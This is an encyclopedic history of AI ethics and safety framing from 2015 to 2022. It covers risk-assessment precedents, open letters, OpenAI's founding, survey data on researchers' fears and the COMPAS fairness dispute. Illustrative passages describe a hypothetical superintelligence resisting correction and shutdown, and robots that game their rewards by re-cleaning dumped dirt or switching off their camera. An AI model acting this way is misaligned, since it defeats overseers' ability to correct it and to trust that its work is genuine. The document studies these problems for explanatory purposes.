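# How AI companies and researchers framed the ethics and risks of AI, 2015 to 2022

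## Technology ethics and risk assessment before the AI companies took them up

AI ethics is the study and practice of judging how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Until the mid-2010s it was mostly an academic interest. Between about 2015 and 2022, large technology companies took it up too. They published principles, set up review boards, hired specialist staff and designed risk-assessment forms, usually under the name "responsible AI". A related field, AI safety, tries to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm, including harm from very capable systems that do not exist yet. Few of the companies' methods were new. Legislators, biologists, engineers and philosophers had been trying since about 1970 to judge technologies before their effects were visible. Their results were mixed, and the companies that adopted their methods faced the same problems.

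### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the central problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people have the power to change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, money, jobs and habits depend on it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote him as saying that by this stage "control has become costly and slow". In a familiar example, manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them clean up the exhaust.

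Collingridge proposed ways around his dilemma, which taken literally would mean that nobody can control any technology. He suggested keeping several technical options open, preferring many small installations to a few huge ones, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and making decisions that can be corrected later. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, including these proposals.

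*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a survey in the UCLA Law Review of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control worked where a new technology did its damage through familiar channels, such as exhaust gases or industrial waste, which regulators could measure without understanding the whole invention. Control also worked in civil aviation and, more controversially, in nuclear power. Nobody in those industries could calculate the odds of a rare disaster well, but competent operators ran the equipment with layers of backup, and almost everyone accepted that the danger needed controlling. The survey's hard cases are technologies whose risks depend mostly on how people respond to them, and technologies that amount to a broad, loosely defined capability. Machine learning fits both descriptions, which is a reason for caution about applying aviation's methods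 to it.

### Assessment offices, containment rules and ethics budgets

In 1972 the United States Congress tried to supply the missing early knowledge by founding the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff wrote studies of new technologies for legislators. The office could advise legislators but had no power to forbid a technology, and Congress cut off its funding in 1995. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that technology assessment in general, like environmental impact assessment, rarely informed decisions in advance as its founders had hoped, and drifted towards easier questions or mere procedure.

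Molecular biologists went further and regulated their own research. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in certain experiments. The following February an international group of scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) allowed most of the work to resume, provided that containment matched the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment. At the lowest, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they passed through air locks, changed their clothes, showered on the way out, and used only organisms whose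 growth the laboratory could confine. The statement deferred some experiments altogether, including the cloning of DNA that contained toxin genes.

The scientists admitted that they were guessing. They had no figures for the probability of the dangers they feared, called their risk ratings interim, and expected to revise them up or down. They also accepted that strict containment reduces the chance of an escape but does not eliminate it. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* says the meeting supplied the model for the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gave the rules the backing of a major funder. It also helped that the work happened inside laboratories and that the technique had no practical application yet, so nobody at Asilomar had a product on the market to defend.

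The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, set aside a share of its budget for research on ethics. James Watson, its first director at NIH, announced the idea at a press conference in October 1988. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the grants that followed for work on "ethical, legal, and social implications", or ELSI. They began at 3 per cent of the NIH genome centre's budget and rose to 5 per cent in 1991. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum. Researchers used the money to study genetic privacy, access to testing, and discrimination by employers and insurers.

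The independence of the programme's working group was harder to secure than its funding. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the group, resigned in protest at interference with its spending and its public positions. Collins denied silencing the group but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy". Troy Duster, the sociologist who stepped in for Andrews, wanted the group to be autonomous, and asked why 95 per cent of the money should go to sequencing and 5 per cent to social consequences, rather than half to each. An independent review, which Collins had helped to commission, found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and the group's work had ended by 1997.

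The programme's research grants continued after the dispute and have lasted more than thirty years, whereas the part of the programme that took positions under its funder's supervision lasted about seven. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which runs the grants, put the 2023 set-aside for them at $23.53 million in *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). In May 2026 NHGRI was proposing to renew the programme almost unchanged (NHGRI, 2026), although advisers whose views it published that month thought it imperative to tell researchers that the money was still available (NHGRI, 2026).

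By the 2010s European funders wanted ethical reflection to be part of the research process, an approach called responsible innovation. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten developed one version partly alongside a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and described it in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). It has four parts: anticipation of possible effects, intended or not; reflexivity, meaning scrutiny of one's own purposes and assumptions; inclusion of people beyond the usual experts; and responsiveness, the capacity to change course as a result. Genus and Stirling think that such programmes neglect power. Participants can end up discussing how best to carry out a project that someone else has already chosen, while barely discussing the choice itself or who is accountable for it.

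### Ethics ahead of the facts

In 2005 the philosopher James Moor, of Dartmouth College, argued that ethicists started work too late. They analysed technologies already in wide use, one at a time, with general moral theories that gave engineers little guidance. In his essay, reprinted in a book as *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2009), Moor describes three stages: introduction, when a technology is a curiosity with few users; permeation, when it spreads; and power, when most people feel its effects. Ethical problems multiply through these stages because new abilities create situations for which nobody has a policy. Moor wanted ethicists to start early, keep revising their judgements as the technology changed, and work with the scientists and engineers building it.

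Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, tried to turn that plea into a method. Brey defines an emerging technology as one in research, development or first introduction, so most of the devices and uses that an ethicist would want to judge do not exist yet. The ethicist can stick to features that any version of the technology will share. Nuclear power, for instance, was going to produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it. Such judgements are fairly safe but few. The ethicist can also forecast particular devices, such as nanoparticles that carry drugs to a chosen part of the body, and examine how people might use them. Brey prefers forecasting because it identifies many more issues, provided that the forecasts come from methodical studies of the future. He concedes that ethics at this point "turns speculative".

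Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, would consider that concession fatal. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) had already criticised the literature on nanotechnology and human enhancement for repeatedly treating remote possibilities as if they were established. A sentence opens with a hypothetical ("if we could stop ageing") and closes with a present obligation ("then to oppose the research is to be complicit in murder"). Nordmann's practical complaint is that ethical concern is scarce, and concern for incredible futures draws it away from developments already under way. Horner, who criticises Moor by name, doubts that anyone can forecast such effects. Grunwald accepts speculation as exploratory philosophy but not as applied ethics.

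Nordmann is right about the slide, but less reliable about which futures are incredible. One of his examples is the proposal to adjust criminal codes in case machines come to act with more agency of their own. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a recent Knight First Amendment Institute essay defending Brey's kind of work, treats AI agents that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision as a matter for analysis now. The essay proposes limiting speculation to plausible extensions of present systems, in institutions much like the present ones, and looking for particular hazards without predicting how everything will turn out. That limit would have ruled out immortality in 2007, but it might well have ruled out today's language models too, since by the essay's own account many people in mid-2022 still thought true linguistic competence would take general, human-level intelligence.

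### Hazard, harm and risk

Engineers and regulators have a drier vocabulary. A hazard is a possible source of damage, and harm is the damage itself. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Residual risk is what remains after precautions. A wet floor is a hazard and a broken hip is a harm; mopping lowers the risk, and the dampness left behind accounts for the residual risk. In its simplest form the calculation is

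risk = likelihood × severity.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to calculate drug doses 50,000 times a year. The program gives a dangerously wrong dose once in every 10,000 calculations, and each error does $20,000 worth of harm, so the hospital can expect five errors and $100,000 of harm a year. The program also freezes once in every 100 calculations, and each delay costs $10, or $5,000 a year in total. The expected harm from wrong doses is twenty times that from freezes, so the hospital should deal with wrong doses first. If a pharmacist's check catches nine errors in ten, the residual risk from wrong doses is $10,000 a year. Failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists and ranks the ways a system can fail, builds on the same reasoning.

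If the program were new, the assessor would not have the figure of one in 10,000, only a rate somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected harm from wrong doses would then be anywhere from $1,000 to $1 million a year. Wrong doses would matter less than the freezes at the low end of that range and be 200 times worse at the high end. The assessor could still pick a value and multiply, but the answer would be a guess. The biologists at Asilomar were in this position, so they graded their precautions by judgement and promised to revise them.

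Even with exact figures, the total would not show who benefits and who is harmed. If the program saves the hospital $300,000 a year in staff time and causes $100,000 of harm, the net gain is $200,000, even if the hospital never pays for the pharmacist's check. But the hospital keeps the savings, while the patients get the wrong doses. The total would be the same if every error fell on children, or on one ethnic group. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this split as typical of innovation, whose benefits tend to be immediate and private while its harms are delayed, diffuse and collective.

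### Deep learning and the firms that could afford it

Deep learning, the technology that set off corporate interest in AI ethics, trains neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple numerical units. A network learns to recognise cats from labelled photographs rather than from rules written by people. For each photograph, a training procedure measures the error in the network's output and slightly adjusts millions of numerical weights to reduce it. The procedure goes through the whole collection many times. The resulting network can be accurate even when nobody can tell from the weights why it gave a particular answer.

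In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto showed what neural networks, a decades-old idea, could do at scale. They trained a network on about 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics processors of the kind sold for video games, and entered it in the annual ImageNet contest. With five guesses allowed per picture, it missed the right label about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up.

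This approach favored those with the most data, the most processors and the money to hire the few people who knew how to combine them. Google bought the Toronto group's start-up in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Facebook hired Yann LeCun to run a new AI laboratory, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng. These firms also owned the products that used the research. Even by 2010, according to *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a better method of predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months of a conference talk. The early stage Collingridge described, when a technology is still easy to change, could end before most outsiders had read the research.

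University research ethics offered little help, because its rules grew out of abuses in medical experiments. In the United States, federal regulations required an institutional review board to approve research on human subjects, defined as living people with whom researchers interact or whose identifiable private information they obtain. Photographs from the public web usually fell outside that definition. Most corporate work fell outside the regulations altogether, because they were tied to federal funding. The regulations also told boards not to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so a board that protected the volunteers photographed for a face-recognition study was not supposed to consider how police might later use the system.

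Facebook provided the best-known example in 2014, when researchers published an experiment on 689,003 of its users. For a week in 2012, the company had shown some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether the mood of their own posts changed. Nobody had asked them for consent to this specific experiment. Cornell University, whose professor Jeffrey Hancock co-wrote the paper, concluded that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results.

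## Public warnings and open letters, 2014 to 2017

The warnings that made AI a public subject were mostly about the danger it might pose to humanity, and had little to do with consent or privacy. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three fellow scientists wrote in the *Independent* that creating artificial intelligence would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. That December he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in October he compared developing it to summoning a demon. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a milder warning in January 2015. He said that machines would first take over many jobs, which should be good if people managed it well, and that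 their intelligence would become a concern a few decades later.

None of the three did AI research. Musk had been reading *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which set out the most careful version of the fear. Bostrom imagined a machine far more capable than any person, pursuing a goal its makers had specified slightly wrongly. Whatever the goal, the machine would do better at it by staying switched on and acquiring money, computers and materials. It would therefore resist correction, even without malice, and people might not be able to stop it.

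### The letter of January 2015

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded the Future of Life Institute, a largely volunteer organisation, in 2014. Hawking and Musk sat on its scientific advisory board. Over the first weekend of 2015, the organisers gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico, excluded reporters, and circulated a draft letter, which they made public on 12 January. Tegmark wanted a text that people who feared superintelligence could sign alongside people such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the press was maligning the field.

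The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long and very mild. The signatories say that AI is progressing steadily, that it might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that researchers should study how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". That phrase is the only reference to harm, and the words "risk", "danger", "safety" and "superintelligence" do not appear. The signatories recommend only more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they "do what we want them to do".

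The letter placed no limits on research and no duties on companies, which helps explain why the three founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed it alongside Bostrom and Hawking. About 150 people signed at the start, and more than 11,000 have signed since.

News coverage made the letter sound far more alarming than it was. The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for more research and made no pledge. *New Scientist* ran "Big science names sign open letter detailing AI danger". The *Guardian* was more accurate, describing a call for research to avoid "pitfalls", but it put Musk's name first. Hawking's and Musk's involvement drew the press coverage, and reporters interpreted the letter in light of what the two men had said the year before.

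The letter's substance was in an attached list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark revised as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Somewhat more than half of it concerns the near future. They ask which jobs machines will take first, and whether the resulting inequality will fall along lines of race, class and gender. They also ask who should be liable when a driverless car kills someone, and what happens to privacy when software can interpret surveillance footage. They list four problems for computer scientists. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure the specification was the right one. Security means protection against tampering. Control means being able to step in afterwards, which they explain as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

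"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a validity failure with a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can score highest by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Verification would not catch the mistake, because the robot meets its specification.

The long-term part covers the same four problems for machines that might outperform people at most mental tasks. It raises Bostrom's worry about shutdown in careful language and quotes a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened in 2008–09. The panel's members reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines would rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, but still wanted more research on it. AI researchers had discussed the subject among themselves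 years before Hawking and Musk discussed it in public.

To justify spending money on something so uncertain, Russell and colleagues compare it to home insurance. A householder buys a policy because a fire is possible, without believing that one is likely. Put as a sum, research that costs C is worth funding if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, and r is the share of the danger that the research removes. Musk offered the institute $10 million for such research three days after the letter came out. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, his gift pays for itself as long as p × r is above one in a million.

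That standard is so low that almost any sufficiently terrible scenario meets it. Nobody can tell by inspection whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion. The comparison with insurance also leaves out r, because an insurer pays after a fire, whereas research may remove none of the danger. The argument supports a modest amount of exploratory work, which is all that was claimed for it, but it doesn't show that this work should take priority over anything else.

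In July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from some 300 applications. Most of the money came from Musk, and the funder Open Philanthropy contributed a smaller share. The total was modest compared with the several hundred million dollars Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind in 2014.

### Weapons, OpenAI and Asilomar

Unlike its first letter, the institute's second called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The organisers presented it in July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories had in mind armed quadcopters that search for people who match a description. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose the targets for those. They argued that autonomous weapons would need only cheap parts and software, not the rare materials that nuclear weapons need,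 so an arms race would make them as common as Kalashnikov rifles, and terrorists and dictators would buy them on the black market.

Opponents of a ban replied that such weapons might spare soldiers' lives and aim more accurately than frightened people do, and that inspectors could not tell a permitted drone from a forbidden one if they differed only in software. Russell, a leading advocate of the ban, recognized the second problem, and his research-priorities document lists as open questions whether autonomy can be defined precisely enough for a ban and whether a ban could be enforced. Diplomats had begun informal talks in Geneva in 2014, so the letter added weight to a process already under way. They set up a formal group of experts at the end of 2016, and companies introduced their own policies on weapons later.

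Musk then co-founded a laboratory, OpenAI. He and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the January letter as a Google researcher, became its research director. The founders promised to work for the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to encourage their researchers to publish. Musk reasoned that if everybody had powerful AI, no single person or company could dominate the rest.

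Bostrom objected that giving everyone a button that can do terrible harm is a poor defence. OpenAI's leaders also saw limits to openness in private. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer, and that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk. Fear of a race to build powerful AI had led to the founding of OpenAI, which became another competitor in that race. The company set out its commitments in a Charter in 2018 and created a profit-making arm in 2019.

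In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. More than a hundred people attended, and the organisers circulated draft principles and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of those voting supported. Some cover present conduct, such as the principle that teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Others concern superintelligence, including one that developers should build it only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Under the principle on "capability caution", people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities, because experts do not agree on any.

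The institute collected signatures from 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people, among them Hawking, Musk, LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution. The meeting resembled the 1975 Asilomar conference mainly in its location. Its participants did not match particular experiments to particular precautions, as the biologists had, and no funder backed the result. The 90 per cent threshold also favoured sentences that people could accept without agreeing on what they required.

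### Accidents with a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) focused on accidents rather than superintelligence. Three of the six researchers worked at Google and one at OpenAI. The paper defines an accident as harmful and unexpected behaviour from a system whose designer had some other task in mind. The researchers thought that extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussion, and that they could make the same points with ordinary machine learning.

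Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, and five things can go wrong with it.

- It may cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase because the direct route is quicker.
- It may game its reward. If it earns points when it sees no mess, it can switch off its camera.
- Its owners cannot check everything it does. It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask somebody about every object.
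- It has to experiment in order to learn, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase shows why these are research problems rather than oversights. A designer can deduct points for breaking the vase, but the room is full of other things to break. The obvious general remedy is to penalise change itself:

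score = reward for cleaning − λ × d(s, s₀).

Here s₀ is the state of the room at the start, s is its state now, d measures the distance between them, and λ sets how much that distance matters. A robot with this score has a reason to stop anybody else from moving the furniture. The designer can instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot is halfway across the room with a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. Choosing d is also difficult, because a spinning fan can be described as constantly changing or as not changing at all.

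The shift to concrete technical problems let researchers run experiments. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including two researchers who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", worked on how people could check an AI system's behavior. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. About 900 of these choices were enough to teach the robot a backflip. Companies later used a version of this method to train chatbots.

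In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues expressed support for work on privacy, fairness and economic effects, but set those subjects aside. Every case in the paper starts with a designer who "had in mind" a harmless task, so none covers a system that does exactly what its owner wants at somebody else's expense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real deployments and finds aspects of each that the original definitions do not cover.

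These researchers also still worried about extreme outcomes. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that one of them, Paul Christiano, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Another, John Schulman, contributed a comment to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as did Sutskever. In that statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, and the 2015 letter contains no similar request.

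### Mars and the blind spot

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, gave the best-known objection to the warnings in March 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might exist one day, but argued that nobody could do anything useful about them yet.

Russell answered with his own Mars analogy, in which the whole human race was planning to move there and nobody had considered what people would breathe on arrival. The two men disagreed about how fast AI was progressing and about whether people could start preparing before they knew what form advanced AI would take. The work with simulated robots supports Russell on preparation. Ng's position has since shifted slightly. In the letter that opens The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of his newsletter about fears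 of AI, he accepts that the technology's power gives the field real problems to solve, but still complains of "fear-mongering" to win publicity or to influence investors and politicians.

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objected in *Nature* in October 2016 that fears about the distant future were distracting researchers from the harm that existing systems were doing. Nordmann had made much the same complaint about nanotechnology. Other researchers were starting to measure discrimination by software at the time. Crawford and Calo called for "social-systems analysis", the study of how a system affects everyone it touches, from its design to its use.

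Crawford and Calo give the example of a program for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they seldom appeared in the training data as people who had needed further treatment. Amodei and colleagues' list of the causes of accidents covers this kind of error, because it includes poorly chosen training data. Crawford and Calo would also examine the hospital guidelines and insurance rules that had shaped the records, which an engineer who only repaired the model would miss.

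The charge of distraction is harder to establish. The 2015 document covers wages, privacy and inequality, and its acknowledgements credit Calo for his comments. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It doesn't settle whether such warnings divert grants, newspaper space or ministers' time, which are more limited than public concern. The institute's first 37 grants went mostly to technical work.

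### What researchers themselves thought

Hawking and Musk implied that experts shared their concerns, and Ng implied the opposite. Early polling was too narrow to settle the question. Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied, and these respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. But two of the groups were made up of people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, and presumably already took the subject seriously.

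Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 researchers with papers at the field's two main conferences of 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting enthusiasts. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, "e.g., human extinction", and a 20 per cent probability to an extremely good one. About 48 per cent wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 per cent a lower one.

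Survey respondents also gave their opinions on an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8 per cent thought it more valuable.

The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a combined forecast of a 50 per cent chance within 45 years. Asked about the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, they gave a figure of 122 years. They also misjudged particular advances. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, which didn't happen, and expected machines to take some 34 years to match the best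 entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest, which took about ten. The survey is better evidence of what researchers believed than of what would happen. The Future of Life Institute was among its funders.

Two of the organisers, Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, helped to run a follow-up survey in autumn 2019. It received 524 replies, a response rate of 17 per cent. By then, 68 per cent of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. On weapons, respondents sided with the 2015 letter. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, though few objected to work on military logistics.

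Later surveys have been larger but have not ended the argument. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction was again about 5 per cent. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the organisers had left out the conferences where people discuss AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that busy senior researchers generally do the same.

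O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, did not use probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who opened the survey, but the responses they analysed come from about 4 per cent of those invited. When asked what worried them most about AI, 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

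O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent as a corrective to talk of extinction, and it does correct the impression that most researchers are preoccupied with it. It is consistent with the 5 per cent in the other surveys, because someone who gives extinction a one-in-twenty chance may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues count a further 4 per cent of the answers separately, under "alignment and control".

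Opinion may also have shifted since that summer. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, a much stronger demand than any in the 2015 letter.

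## How measured discrimination became a company concern

While Hawking and Musk were warning about machines that did not exist yet, other outsiders were finding discrimination in products already in use. In May 2015 Google launched its Photos app, which sorted users' pictures by subject. The next month Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, noticed that the app had grouped pictures of him and a friend, both of them black, under the heading "Gorillas", and he complained on Twitter. According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, answered about two hours later and asked for permission to look at his account. According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015), Google said it was "appalled", and Zunger told Alciné that this was high on his list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen".

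According to NDTV, Zunger said that image recognition can go wrong when something obscures a face, and that different skin tones and lighting need different processing of contrast. Google's lasting remedy was simply to stop the app from using the label. *Wired* tested the app in 2018 with tens of thousands of animal photographs and found that it would not identify gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. The *New York Times* found in 2023 that it still could not find gorillas. Removing the label prevented a repeat of the insult, but it did not show whether the software had become better at recognising black people. One screenshot also could not show how often the software made such mistakes, which had to be counted.

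### The COMPAS dispute

Journalists made the most influential early measurement of discrimination. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, describes how the investigative news organisation tested COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The company Northpointe sold the score, which runs from 1 to 10, and calculated it from 137 questions that defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* notes that none of the questions is about race, but one asks whether a parent ever went to jail. Northpointe told the reporters roughly what went into the formula but kept the calculation secret.

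ProPublica could test the scores without the formula. It used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, mostly to decide whether to release them. The reporters then matched names and birth dates to court and jail records to see who had been arrested again within two years. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, and they counted a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction of reoffending.

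| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to have been rated lower risk.

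Northpointe emphasised the last row, where a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Statisticians call this predictive parity. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejects the charge of bias "unequivocally", complains that the reporters ignored the two groups' different rates of reoffending, and calls its scales "equally accurate for blacks and whites".

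Both sides had done their sums correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together, because four quantities in any group are tied by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
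- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, with base rates of reoffending of 0.5 and 0.4, and a risk score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups. In group A, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 65 per cent of them, or 325. Because they make up 60 per cent of everyone flagged, the score must also flag about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.43. In group B, 400 people reoffend. The score flags 260 of them and about 173 of the 600 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.29. A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group, but a person who does not reoffend is about one and a half times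 as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

Better software would not have removed this gap unless it predicted perfectly. Northpointe could have equalized the error rates only by giving up predictive parity. To raise group B's false positive rate to 0.43 while keeping its FNR at 0.35, the score would have to flag 260 people who would not reoffend as well as the 260 reoffenders. Group B's PPV would then fall to 0.5, and judges would have to read the same score as a 60 per cent risk for a defendant in one group and a 50 per cent risk for a defendant in the other. Two other teams, led by Jon Kleinberg and Sam Corbett-Davies, reached closely related results at about the same time.

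The identity doesn't determine which kind of equality a court should want. Chouldechova's answer depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, the difference in average penalty between black and white defendants who would not reoffend is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a rule that kept everyone with a medium or high score in jail for ten more days would hold the black defendants in this group about two days longer, on average, than the white ones. If a high score brought help with housing or drug treatment instead, the same gap would give the black defendants more help on average. Northpointe's reply shows that a judge could read the score in the same way for everybody, but it doesn't answer the complaint of a defendant who was never going to reoffend.

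Both sides also had to use new arrests and charges as a stand-in for new crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score can satisfy Northpointe's test while reproducing that difference. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces an error in ProPublica's data to the way the reporters applied the two-year cut-off, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error distorts the PPV but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so it doesn't undermine ProPublica's main finding. Other people could find the error because ProPublica had published its data, whereas Northpointe had not published its formula.

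### Naming the companies

Northpointe was a specialist supplier to courts and prisons. Two years later, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) brought the same kind of measurement to the large technology companies. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++.

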